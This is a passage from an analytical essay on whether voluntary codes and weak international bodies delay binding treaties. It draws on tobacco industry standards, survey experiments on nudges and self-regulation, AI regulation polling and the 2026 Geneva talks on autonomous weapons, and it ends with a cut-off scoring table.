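The companies knew they had a credibility problem. Weishaar and colleagues describe how the companies sought more respectable allies, such as business associations, trade unions and a tobacco growers' group they had founded themselves. The companies were also divided. Philip Morris publicly presented itself as broadly sympathetic to a treaty while it looked for third parties who could oppose it more aggressively, and the other companies remained openly against it. This division made it awkward to present a joint code as the industry's sincere alternative.

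Bad luck may also have played a small part. BBC News published its report on the morning of 11 September 2001, a few hours before the attacks, so the launch must have lost much of its publicity. But the companies had until the next round of talks in November to try again, and by then WHO was publicly attacking the standards.

### What the companies did and did not achieve

The standards did not delay the treaty. In September 2001 Brundtland hoped for an agreement by the middle of 2003, and in late November a WHO official thought the talks were still on target for adoption in May 2003. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* records that the World Health Assembly adopted the treaty unanimously on 21 May 2003. If the standards had worked even partly as a substitute for the treaty, the talks should have missed that deadline.

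It might still have weakened the treaty, but Weishaar and colleagues found no sign in the documents that the voluntary measures substantively affected the international talks. The result on advertising does not look like a victory for the companies either, since the treaty requires its members to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, as far as their constitutions allow. The constitutional exception fits the argument, made by advertising associations allied with the companies, that a complete ban would violate freedom of speech. But a government with strong constitutional protection for speech would have wanted an exception anyway.

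Lobbying governments directly seems to have been more useful to the companies than the code. They regarded Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia as key countries that could raise objections. Germany reportedly pressed other governments to weaken the treaty, and Russia and Turkey opposed giving it priority over trade agreements. Within countries, the companies encouraged economics and trade ministries to get involved, partly to promote voluntary agreements as an alternative to the treaty, and believed this had worked in the UK, Germany and Japan. In Argentina and Mexico, they apparently got weak rules in place before stricter ones could be introduced. Argentina signed the treaty in September 2003 but had not ratified it when Weishaar and colleagues published their study nine years later.

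A company can keep using a voluntary code to defend its conduct at home long after the code has failed to stop a treaty. Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz found that the tobacco companies went on promoting the standards and youth smoking programmes as an alternative to the treaty even after governments had adopted it. BAT's *Marketing our products responsibly* still dates the company's international marketing principles to 2001, under the heading "A well-established approach".

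### Comparing the chemicals and tobacco codes

The chemicals codes helped build a treaty largely because they gave negotiators material to reuse. The tobacco standards offered very little. Without an audit body, they would have produced no independent record of which companies complied, and their limits were often weaker than existing laws. Even if every company had followed them for ten years, tobacco treaty negotiators would have learned less from them than chemicals negotiators learned from a few years of import decisions on 27 chemicals.

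The tobacco companies' motive was easier to see because their voluntary code appeared in the middle of treaty talks, which raised the question of why anyone needed it. The pesticide code of 1985 came more than a decade before treaty talks on consent began, so nobody could compare it with a rival text. An observer in 1985 could reasonably have suspected that chemical exporters would use the code to avoid law, and its legal form would not have settled the matter. The consent procedure of 1989 was better evidence that the code was a first step towards binding law, because it gave importing governments decisions to make and left a record of them.

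But the differences between the codes may matter less than the strength of the opposition to each treaty. No group of governments was determined enough to stop either treaty, whereas opposition from the United States alone was enough to end work on the biological weapons protocol. Early talks and public exposure protected the tobacco treaty from three companies, but might not have protected it from the United States or a large bloc of developing countries.

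Companies rather than states sponsored the tobacco standards, so the standards' failure is weak evidence that decoys created by governments will fail. It is more relevant to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. BAT could lobby delegations and pay for legal opinions, but it had no vote and could not block consensus. The standards could replace the treaty only if enough governments preferred them. By contrast, when the United States proposed a nonbinding forest arrangement in 2000, it was taking part in the negotiations and could refuse to accept anything more.

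## Experiments on whether voluntary measures weaken support for binding rules

The tobacco companies offered a voluntary code because they hoped it would make governments less interested in a treaty. Dimitrov expects the public to react similarly when governments announce an empty institution. The case studies can't settle whether people do, because nobody can rerun the forest talks without the Forum, but researchers can run a small version of the comparison in a survey. They describe a problem and a proposed law, offer or describe a milder measure to a random half of the respondents, and count how many in each half support the law. Because the halves are chosen at random, the milder measure very probably caused any large difference between them.

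### Companies' own environmental programmes

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules, to test whether companies could use a modest voluntary programme to head off a stricter law. Malhotra explained the reasoning in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). A company that does more than the law requires signals to citizens, activists and politicians that it is dealing with the problem, so a costly regulation looks unnecessary. One of Malhotra's examples is that stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply, which may make a government less likely to impose a tax.

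Researchers told respondents about voluntary programmes in which firms restrained their own behaviour, then measured whether the respondents still wanted government rules. The experiments covered six environmental issues. Audubon, an American bird-conservation group, helped arrange the study of activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups of respondents less inclined to seek much tougher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

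*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) defines the depth of a voluntary effort as how much the companies commit to, and its breadth as how far they act together. A "shallow" measure goes only slightly beyond the legal minimum. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, breadth made up for much of the missing depth, so the voluntary measure did not have to be nearly as strict as the law it displaced.

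That is worrying for international institutions, which often have many members but require little of them. Every state takes part in the UN Forum on Forests, and people who have read neither text might be less impressed by a treaty that only half of those states had joined. But the comparison with companies is loose, because a state promises almost nothing by joining the Forum, while companies in a voluntary programme have promised to change what they do.

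The result for officials may matter more than the result for voters, because officials decide which proposals a government takes up. Dimitrov's account is mainly about public pressure. But if officials also lose interest in a law once companies have acted, a voluntary measure could prevent the law without changing public opinion much.

The result for activists is harder to reconcile with the forest case, where the groups that followed the talks were not deceived. Those groups had watched the process for years, whereas a survey respondent judges from a short description. They also had little reason to see the Forum as progress, since it restrained nobody.

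People may be right to lose interest in a law if companies have already solved most of the problem, since the law may then add cost for little gain. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, note that self-regulation can be cheaper to arrange than public regulation, but that its benefits may also be smaller and depend on companies meaning what they promise. A fall in support for a law is therefore a problem only if people think the voluntary measure achieves more than it does.

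### A mild measure and a carbon tax

In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein describe how they came to test a similar worry about "nudges", which steer people without forbidding or taxing anything, usually by changing what happens if they do nothing. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped make nudges popular, complained that critics had cited only one source for a claim about them, an opinion column that Loewenstein had co-written. Hagmann and Ho read this and were puzzled that nobody had collected any evidence.

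In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. They all read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge that would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Some could choose only between the tax and no policy, and 70 per cent of them chose the tax. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55 per cent of them chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge.

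The researchers repeated the test in several forms. In some, respondents made the two decisions one after the other, and the researchers varied the order.

| Respondents and proposal | Support for the tax when it came alone or first | Support when the nudge was available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 800 online, carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| Same survey, tax described as more costly | 46% | 38% |
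| 802 online, costly carbon tax | 45% | 26% |
| Same survey, but with a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 online, carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| Same survey, higher social security tax and a pension nudge | 59% | 41% |
| 641 policy-school graduates, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| Same graduates, higher social security tax and a pension nudge | 64% | 54% |
| 757 online, carbon tax | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell in all nine comparisons where the nudge addressed the same problem. Four of the falls were small enough that each could be due to chance, but chance is a poor explanation for all nine together. A nudge about pensions did not change support for the carbon tax, so the falls were not just reluctance to approve two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first did not make people less willing to support the nudge.

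The policy-school graduates' support for the carbon tax fell by about as much as other people's did, despite their expertise. Nearly all of them were educated to master's level or higher, and just over half had held a job that involved public policy.

In the survey of 1,208 people, about 61 of every 100 who decided on the carbon tax first supported the tax, compared with about 43 of every 100 who decided on the nudge first. The order of the questions therefore changed the answers of about 18 people in 100, or roughly three in ten of the tax's supporters. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 28 in 100. It is also a net figure, since a few people may have moved the other way.

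A loss of 18 people in a hundred turned a majority into a minority here only because support was already close to half. If 80 in a hundred want a law, the same loss leaves 62, so a mild measure is most likely to end majority support for a proposal when that majority is narrow.

### What removed the effect

The final experiment tested whether explanations could restore the support for a carbon tax that was lost when people decided on the nudge first. Among those people, 60 per cent supported the tax, compared with 70 per cent of people who decided on the tax first. Support in the nudge-first group rose to 72 per cent when the researchers explained that the nudge would do little because most emissions come from other sources, and to 73 per cent when they explained that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes.

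About 82 per cent of people supported the nudge without the warning and 79 per cent with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that people who want to keep a weak institution while arguing for a treaty can be honest about the institution's limits without destroying support for it.

Hagmann and colleagues conclude that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem at little cost. In most of the surveys, people wrongly rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax. But even those who knew the tax would do more became less willing to choose it once the nudge was available. The researchers suspect wishful thinking, which is harder to keep up when people have just heard the facts.

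The last experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because the researchers did not give the same information to people who decided on the tax first. News that most emissions come from elsewhere, or that other taxes might fall, could make a carbon tax more attractive even to people who had not heard of the nudge. The information restored support for the tax, but perhaps not by correcting a false belief about the nudge.

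The nudge let households opt out, but it would have placed a legal duty on electricity companies and probably cut some emissions. So the experiments show that a weak policy can displace a strong one, which is slightly different from showing that an institution without any powers can do so.

### Credible promises in Switzerland

Research from Switzerland gets closer to that question because it compares voluntary measures that differ in credibility. *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision* (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022) explains that Swiss campaigners wanted a binding version of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and used that nonbinding text as the basis for a proposed constitutional amendment, the Responsible Business Initiative.

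In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people. About 60 per cent initially supported state intervention. Telling respondents about corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

If voluntary measures weaken support for binding rules only when people find them credible, a body without powers should have little effect as a decoy on people who know it has none. The Swiss result also suggests that the tobacco companies' unaudited standards would persuade few people.

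But a survey can describe a voluntary initiative clearly enough for people to judge it. Someone who hears about a new UN body on the news may learn its name and that 190 governments support it, but not that it has no money.

In another Swiss survey experiment, with 1,941 people, Kolcava and colleagues studied support for arrangements in which government and companies share the work of regulation. They found that people supported these more when many groups took part in the decisions, when monitoring was strong and transparent, and when failure would trigger government intervention. Such a trigger might ease the fear that a voluntary scheme will become permanent, but a clause that only resembles a trigger might do the same. For example, the five-year clause in the forest resolution set no consequence if deforestation continued.

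### When voluntary action raises support for a law

Voluntary measures can also increase support for binding rules. Dana and Nadler ran two studies of how people respond when companies announce a change in their practices and lawmakers then propose to make the same practice compulsory. The announcement might persuade people that the companies are already dealing with the problem, or that the problem is real and deserves a law. Dana and Nadler found that announcements could increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political views.

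This result may be consistent with that of Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, because the two studies asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than what companies had volunteered to do, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring everyone to do what some companies already did. A voluntary measure may well make a similar law look reasonable and a much stricter one look excessive. This is a guess, because the studies also differed in other ways, but it fits the history of hazardous chemicals, where governments easily turned a voluntary consent procedure into a treaty requiring much the same procedure.

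If that is right, a weak voluntary measure could both help produce a treaty and keep it modest, as the Copenhagen Accord may have done with the Paris Agreement.

### Estuary partnerships in the United States

Surveys of this kind don't measure how spending years in a voluntary process affects people. Lubell (2004), in *Collaborative Environmental Institutions*, studied such a process in the National Estuary Program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency runs for coastal waters where rivers meet the sea. The programme brings officials, landowners, businesses and environmental groups together to write a management plan. The plan relies on incentives such as grants and on people's willingness to cooperate in carrying it out.

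Lubell compared estuaries inside and outside the programme, using repeated surveys of more than 800 people. Consensus was higher where the programme existed, but cooperation was no different. The partnerships seem to have changed what people thought of one another's positions more than what they did together.

The comparison was not a true experiment, because states nominate estuaries for the programme and may choose places where people already get along. Lubell did not measure water quality in this comparison, so it is unknown whether the estuaries became cleaner or dirtier. The finding also doesn't show whether participants became less keen on binding rules. It does suggest how a weak institution, such as the UN Commission on Sustainable Development, could keep its participants' loyalty.

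### Surveys about AI regulation

There seems to be no published experiment that tells people about a voluntary AI commitment and then measures their support for an AI law or treaty. The nearest evidence is about whether people prefer public or private rules.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either government or technology companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

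People chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, but they preferred government regulation to self-regulation by only about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by about the same amount. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority, while those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. On average, people rated even the less popular options favourably.

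Those small gaps suggest that many people care more about whether AI rules aim at safety than about who writes them. If so, a company pledge that sounded serious about safety might satisfy some of them. But respondents chose between two future arrangements without being told of any existing company pledge, so the survey can't show whether one would have changed their minds.

The preference for binding rules looks much stronger in some American polling. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred required review of AI models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. The institute is an advocacy group, and a direct choice between "required" and "voluntary" draws attention to that difference. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to weigh three features at once, so the two results could both be accurate.

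If the Swiss result holds for AI, a company pledge would substantially reduce demand for a law only if people found the pledge credible. A pledge that governments endorse at a summit might be more credible than one from companies alone.

Voluntary pledges could affect support for regulation by changing people's trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people with high trust in AI may be less supportive of government intervention, while people who trust the government tend to support both soft and strong regulation. The relationship between trust in AI companies and support for regulation depended on whether the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was. These findings are correlations, so we can't tell from them whether a pledge that raised trust would also lower support for regulation.

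Polls taken over time give a rough check. The polling firm YouGov found in 2024 that American support for regulating AI had grown since the previous year, while governments and companies were announcing summits and voluntary commitments. The announcements therefore did not cause an overall decline in support, though it might have grown faster without them.

### From survey answers to treaties

The November 2020 vote on Switzerland's Responsible Business Initiative offers a rough check on the survey answers. According to economiesuisse's *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative* (2020), a statement from a business federation that welcomed the result, 50.7 per cent voted in favour. The initiative failed because it also needed a majority of the 26 cantons and won only 8, and a milder law took effect instead. About 60 per cent of respondents in the Swiss experiment had supported state intervention,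 but that question was more general than the one on the ballot, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Most of the experiments concern domestic policy, where a government could pass the law if enough of its voters wanted it. Treaty talks have more demanding decision rules. Under a consensus rule, strong public demand for a forest treaty in Canada would not have changed Brazil's position. A weak institution can prevent a treaty through public opinion only if it reduces voters' demand for the treaty in countries that oppose it but might otherwise have given way, or if it leads the treaty's supporters to stop pushing for it.

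The surveys probably also overstate how much an international body can affect ordinary voters. They told everyone in their treatment groups about the milder measure, but few people could name the UN Forum on Forests, and a body can't reassure people who have never heard of it. The results for activists, officials and policy graduates are therefore a better guide to treaty politics than those for the general public, although none of these groups was deciding on a treaty.

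The carbon-tax respondents made their choices within minutes of reading about the nudge. Effects measured that soon often fade, and a real problem may get worse while people wait for a weak measure to work. But an institution that meets every year gives ministers something new to announce each time, which might renew the effect. Researchers could learn something by asking the same people again a year later, though a year is short compared with the two decades of annual meetings on biological weapons that passed before members set up a group to work on verification again.

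## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, longer than they have negotiated over any other use of AI. They have agreed on eleven principles and some draft elements of rules, and in November 2026 they agreed to two more years of talks. Armed forces are already using these weapons, and alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East was growing when delegates met that month, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report.

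### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The talks take place under a 1980 convention restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its specific rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, as Magnus Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold writes a newsletter on arms negotiations and favours a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would be the sixth protocol. Supporters can point to the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers, which governments agreed before anyone had used the weapon in war.

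The convention has 128 parties, including all the main military powers, and by long practice they decide by consensus. They last adopted a protocol in 2003.

The convention's parties can make binding law and have done so five times, so it is not an empty institution. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so the United States or Russia could let the others write one and stay out, as the United States did with the laser protocol until 2009. Their resistance suggests that they expect a protocol to affect them even if they never join, perhaps by making autonomous weapons harder to defend in public or to use alongside allies.

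### From informal meetings to a rolling text

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that the parties start negotiating a binding instrument, but the proposal did not win consensus.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed, for example, that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also agreed that the convention is "an appropriate framework" for the subject. Most of the principles restated existing law, and none banned anything.

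Treaty supporters tried again at the review conference of December 2021. The United States, which had proposed a nonbinding code of conduct shortly before, opposed treaty negotiations, as did Russia, India and other states. The parties gave the experts ten more days of meetings to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view. Also in 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president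 of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called on states to agree on a ban by 2026. They renewed the call in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The experts adopted their elements on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on the official documents, the elements include a working description of the weapons. The description excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. Under the elements, armed forces should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the time and area of operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. Governments should also guard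 against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily.

That is more specific than the principles of 2019, though the experts again agreed that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. But the elements are weaker than many delegations wanted. Løvold reports that American and Russian representatives deleted or weakened widely supported provisions at the September session. The ICRC complained that the group had not agreed on any actual prohibitions or restrictions. For example, a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

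### The American political declaration of 2023

The United States also pursued a nonbinding agreement outside Geneva. In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, it announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it published a revised version that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not.

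Governments that endorse the declaration agree to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their working lives and keep the ability to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this provision from the November text. The declaration prohibits no weapon and has no means of checking compliance.

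Campaigners saw it as a substitute for a treaty, and the timing gave them some reason to. The United States announced it a week before Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for binding rules. The United States had already offered a nonbinding code in 2021 and would propose another nonbinding document in 2026, so it was plainly presenting voluntary rules as the better alternative to law.

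But the declaration covers all military uses of AI, including many that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Austria and Ireland endorsed it and kept demanding a treaty. The parties in Geneva also strengthened the experts' mandate in the same month the revised declaration came out. If the United States hoped that other governments would settle for the declaration, few treaty supporters seem to have done so.

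### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The parties met from 16 to 20 November to decide what should follow the experts' elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. They argued that governments should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating, without another round of discussion first.

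The United States wanted a nonbinding document and proposed spending up to five years on it. It argued that governments could apply such a document at once, without ratifying anything, and revise it as technology changed. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject, had proposed a compromise in October. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) describes it as a mandate to negotiate a protocol, allowing one year more than the seven states wanted.

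| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Days of meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A nonbinding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Support for binding rules was broad. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution urging the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was among the nine that abstained. But a government could vote for "an instrument" while wanting a voluntary one. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count made halfway through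 the conference by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, is a better guide. That count may be slightly too high, because according to the legal news service Jurist it includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding text.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, and the parties never adopted one, or any rules of procedure. They had to cancel some formal meetings, which were replaced by closed sessions. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text of Schialer's proposal changed in those sessions. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

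On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone in the room could explain. During the night, treaty supporters retreated to a protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and nonbinding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". Delegates had heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 the phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the meeting ended after four.

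The word "elaborate" may matter less than the hours spent on it suggest, because UN bodies sometimes use it to mean writing a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a resolution, sponsored by Russia, that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one in 2024. Treaty supporters gave up more when they accepted "instrument" in place of "protocol" and lost the reference to prohibitions.

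Under the final document, the experts are to write an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how armed forces should implement them. They will also consider whether the law needs to develop further. In their report, due in 2028, they will recommend what legal status the instrument should have, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts, and then the parties, will decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a protocol at either stage.

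The mandate is still firmer than the forest clause of 2000, which only required governments to consider what a mandate might contain. It also goes further than the group's earlier instructions, which
 moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements" in 2023, because the experts are now to work on the instrument itself. The parties also agreed to pay for one more full-time staff member to handle the extra work.

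### How participants judged the result

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a deeply divided world. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), his foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, but acknowledged that most states had wanted a binding instrument and that the consensus rule had made immediate agreement on one impossible. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni said the experts should now work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow under regulation. The mandate doesn't rule out that reading, but it is a generous one, since Russia had just removed prohibitions and restrictions from the text.

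The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The harshest verdict came from Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. He may well be right about the delay, but the experts have a drafting task, a deadline and an explicit duty to address whether the result should be law, and the parties have the power to make it law. The Forum on Forests had no comparable power. The mandate is weak because of who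 must agree, and the ICRC's complaint describes that weakness more accurately than "empty" does.

### Are the talks a decoy?

Treaty opponents have found the forum useful. A state that wants no treaty should prefer a venue where it has a veto, and both the United States and Russia have argued for keeping the subject there. According to Jurist, Russia cited its own earlier paper, in which it argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests within the consensus framework. The American proposal of November would have kept governments busy with a voluntary text until 2031.

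However, treaty opponents did not create the forum to avoid a treaty. Governments on both sides wanted to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, when few of them had a settled view. The opponents also do not use the forum to conceal their position. Russia says openly that existing law is enough, and the United States says it wants voluntary rules.

Russia's conduct in November also does not fit the decoy account well. A government that valued the talks as a distraction would want them to run smoothly, but Russia stopped the conference from adopting even an agenda. In 2002 the United States tried to prevent the annual meetings on biological weapons that it had once proposed. Both governments seem to have worried that talks without powers could still produce results. The American position is closer to a decoy, because the United States was willing to keep talking as long as the result was not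 binding. However, it made that condition public.

The talks have not reassured people much either. Løvold reports that 94 per cent of British respondents in a recent poll supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. The true figure may be lower, because the Future of Life Institute was involved in the poll and a treaty is easy to approve of in a survey. But campaigners have kept up their demands through twelve years of meetings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that talks calm the public.

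The forum may have delayed a treaty by giving the treaty's supporters a reason to wait. Under the consensus rule, supporters had a veto just as opponents did. Stop Killer Robots had told governments in advance to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Any one of the seven states behind the one-year deadline could have rejected the mandate on the last night, which would probably have ended the expert group and made it easier to start again elsewhere. None did, perhaps because they wanted to protect the work already in the draft or to avoid blame for a collapse that Russia had done most to cause.

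The Geneva forum can fairly be blamed for a delay of probably a few years at most. It cannot have prevented a treaty that included the United States and Russia, because such a treaty was never achievable. A treaty among willing states was more realistic, and the case that the forum delayed one is stronger than the similar case against the Forum on Forests, because so many governments say they want binding rules. They might have had them some years ago. But before the war in Ukraine, campaigners could point to few known victims, and many European governments did not want a treaty without the main military powers.

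### Negotiating without the opponents

Treaty supporters have left this forum twice before. In May 1996 the parties to the convention tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They wrote the treaty in Oslo, where delegates could decide by vote, and 122 states signed it in December 1997.

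Something similar happened with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006 the parties rejected negotiations and agreed only to more expert discussions. Norway immediately announced its own process, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The weak result in Geneva did not hold treaty supporters back on either occasion. It seems to have persuaded them that they would get no further there, and they finished a treaty elsewhere within two years.

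States that leave a forum to negotiate their own treaty can later use the forum's consensus rule to block a weaker agreement there. The United States and other military powers went on to seek a weaker protocol on cluster munitions in Geneva. In 2011 states that had joined the ban helped to defeat that protocol, because they feared it would make the weapons respectable again.

The main drawback is that opponents of the bans stay out. The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined the ban on anti-personnel mines or the ban on cluster munitions. The bans may still have affected some of them. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for two decades after 1997, but it began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send mines as well in 2024.

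Members can also leave. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions ban in 2025, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, which never joined it. Those countries would be unlikely to join a treaty on autonomous weapons that did not bind Russia. 日本時事新聞 makes a similar argument about Japan, because such a treaty would limit Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'.

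This approach may also work less well for autonomous weapons than it did for mines. A mine is easy to recognise, and a government can destroy its stockpile in front of witnesses. But whether a drone chooses its own targets can depend on software that an operator can change in minutes, so campaigners would find it harder to prove that a country had used a banned weapon and to shame it.

Moving the talks out of Geneva would sacrifice less legal reach than it seems. A Geneva protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so if Russia and the United States refused to join, it would have much the same reach as a treaty written elsewhere. The case for staying rests on the hope that the military powers will accept rules they helped to write. The laser protocol supports this somewhat, because the United States eventually joined it. But the rules on autonomous weapons have weakened each time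 treaty supporters have tried to win over those powers.

Some interest has emerged in moving the issue out of the convention, but no government seems to have announced a process for doing so. The General Assembly, which decides by majority, held its own consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025. It could set up negotiations, as it did for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Belgium warned in October 2026 that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the convention. Since the conference, Tegmark has urged frustrated states to take the issue elsewhere, and Løvold has written that serious states will now have to do so. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officers want governments to be ready to consider such a move.

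So far governments have kept returning the question to Geneva. In October, 163 states supported the resolution addressed to the convention's parties, and the seven states proposed a protocol to the convention. Many governments may now want to wait for the experts' 2028 report before trying anything else. But Canada and Norway each acted within months of a disappointing conference, and the experts do not meet again until 1 March 2027.

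## Signs that tell a decoy from a first step

Observers often disagree about what to call a weak institution, as they did after the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons. The UN climate conferences adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, so they can make law when their members agree. An essay in The Cairo Review (2023) still applied Dimitrov's word "empty" to the conferences in general, because nearly thirty years of them had failed to prevent dangerous warming. Using the word for both these conferences and the Forum on Forests makes it mean little more than "disappointing".

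Seven signs are more useful because an observer can check them against public records without first deciding who acted in good faith. The observer should score the body's own mandate and ignore the powers of any treaty the body belongs to.

- Sponsor: a government or company that had opposed binding rules on the subject made the first recorded proposal for the body, or for a nonbinding arrangement in the talks that produced it.
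- Empty mandate: the founding text gives the body no authority to negotiate a binding rule, no money for programmes and no power to require reports. All three must be missing.
- Veto: the body's written rules let a single opponent of binding rules block its decisions.
- Excuse: an opponent officially cites the body as a reason to reject a particular proposal for binding rules, or for talks on them elsewhere.
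- Missed review: a scheduled review at which governments were to decide what comes next ends without a treaty or talks on one.
- Falling demand: fewer governments formally ask for binding rules five years after the body's creation than when it began.
- Treaty parts: the body has an agreed definition of what a treaty would cover, a tested method for carrying out or checking the rules, permanent staff, or comparable data from at least half its members. The score is the number of these it has, and a high score counts against a decoy.

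Membership is not one of the signs, because the norm of environmental multilateralism that Dimitrov described would lead states to join a decoy as readily as a sincere first step.

The table leaves out the Commission on Sustainable Development because there was no treaty for it to displace. The last two rows give the evidence on intention and the legal outcome, the two things the signs are supposed to help predict.

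| | Forest forum | Copenhagen accord | Biological weapons meetings | Autonomous weapons talks | Chemicals procedure | Tobacco standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Yes |
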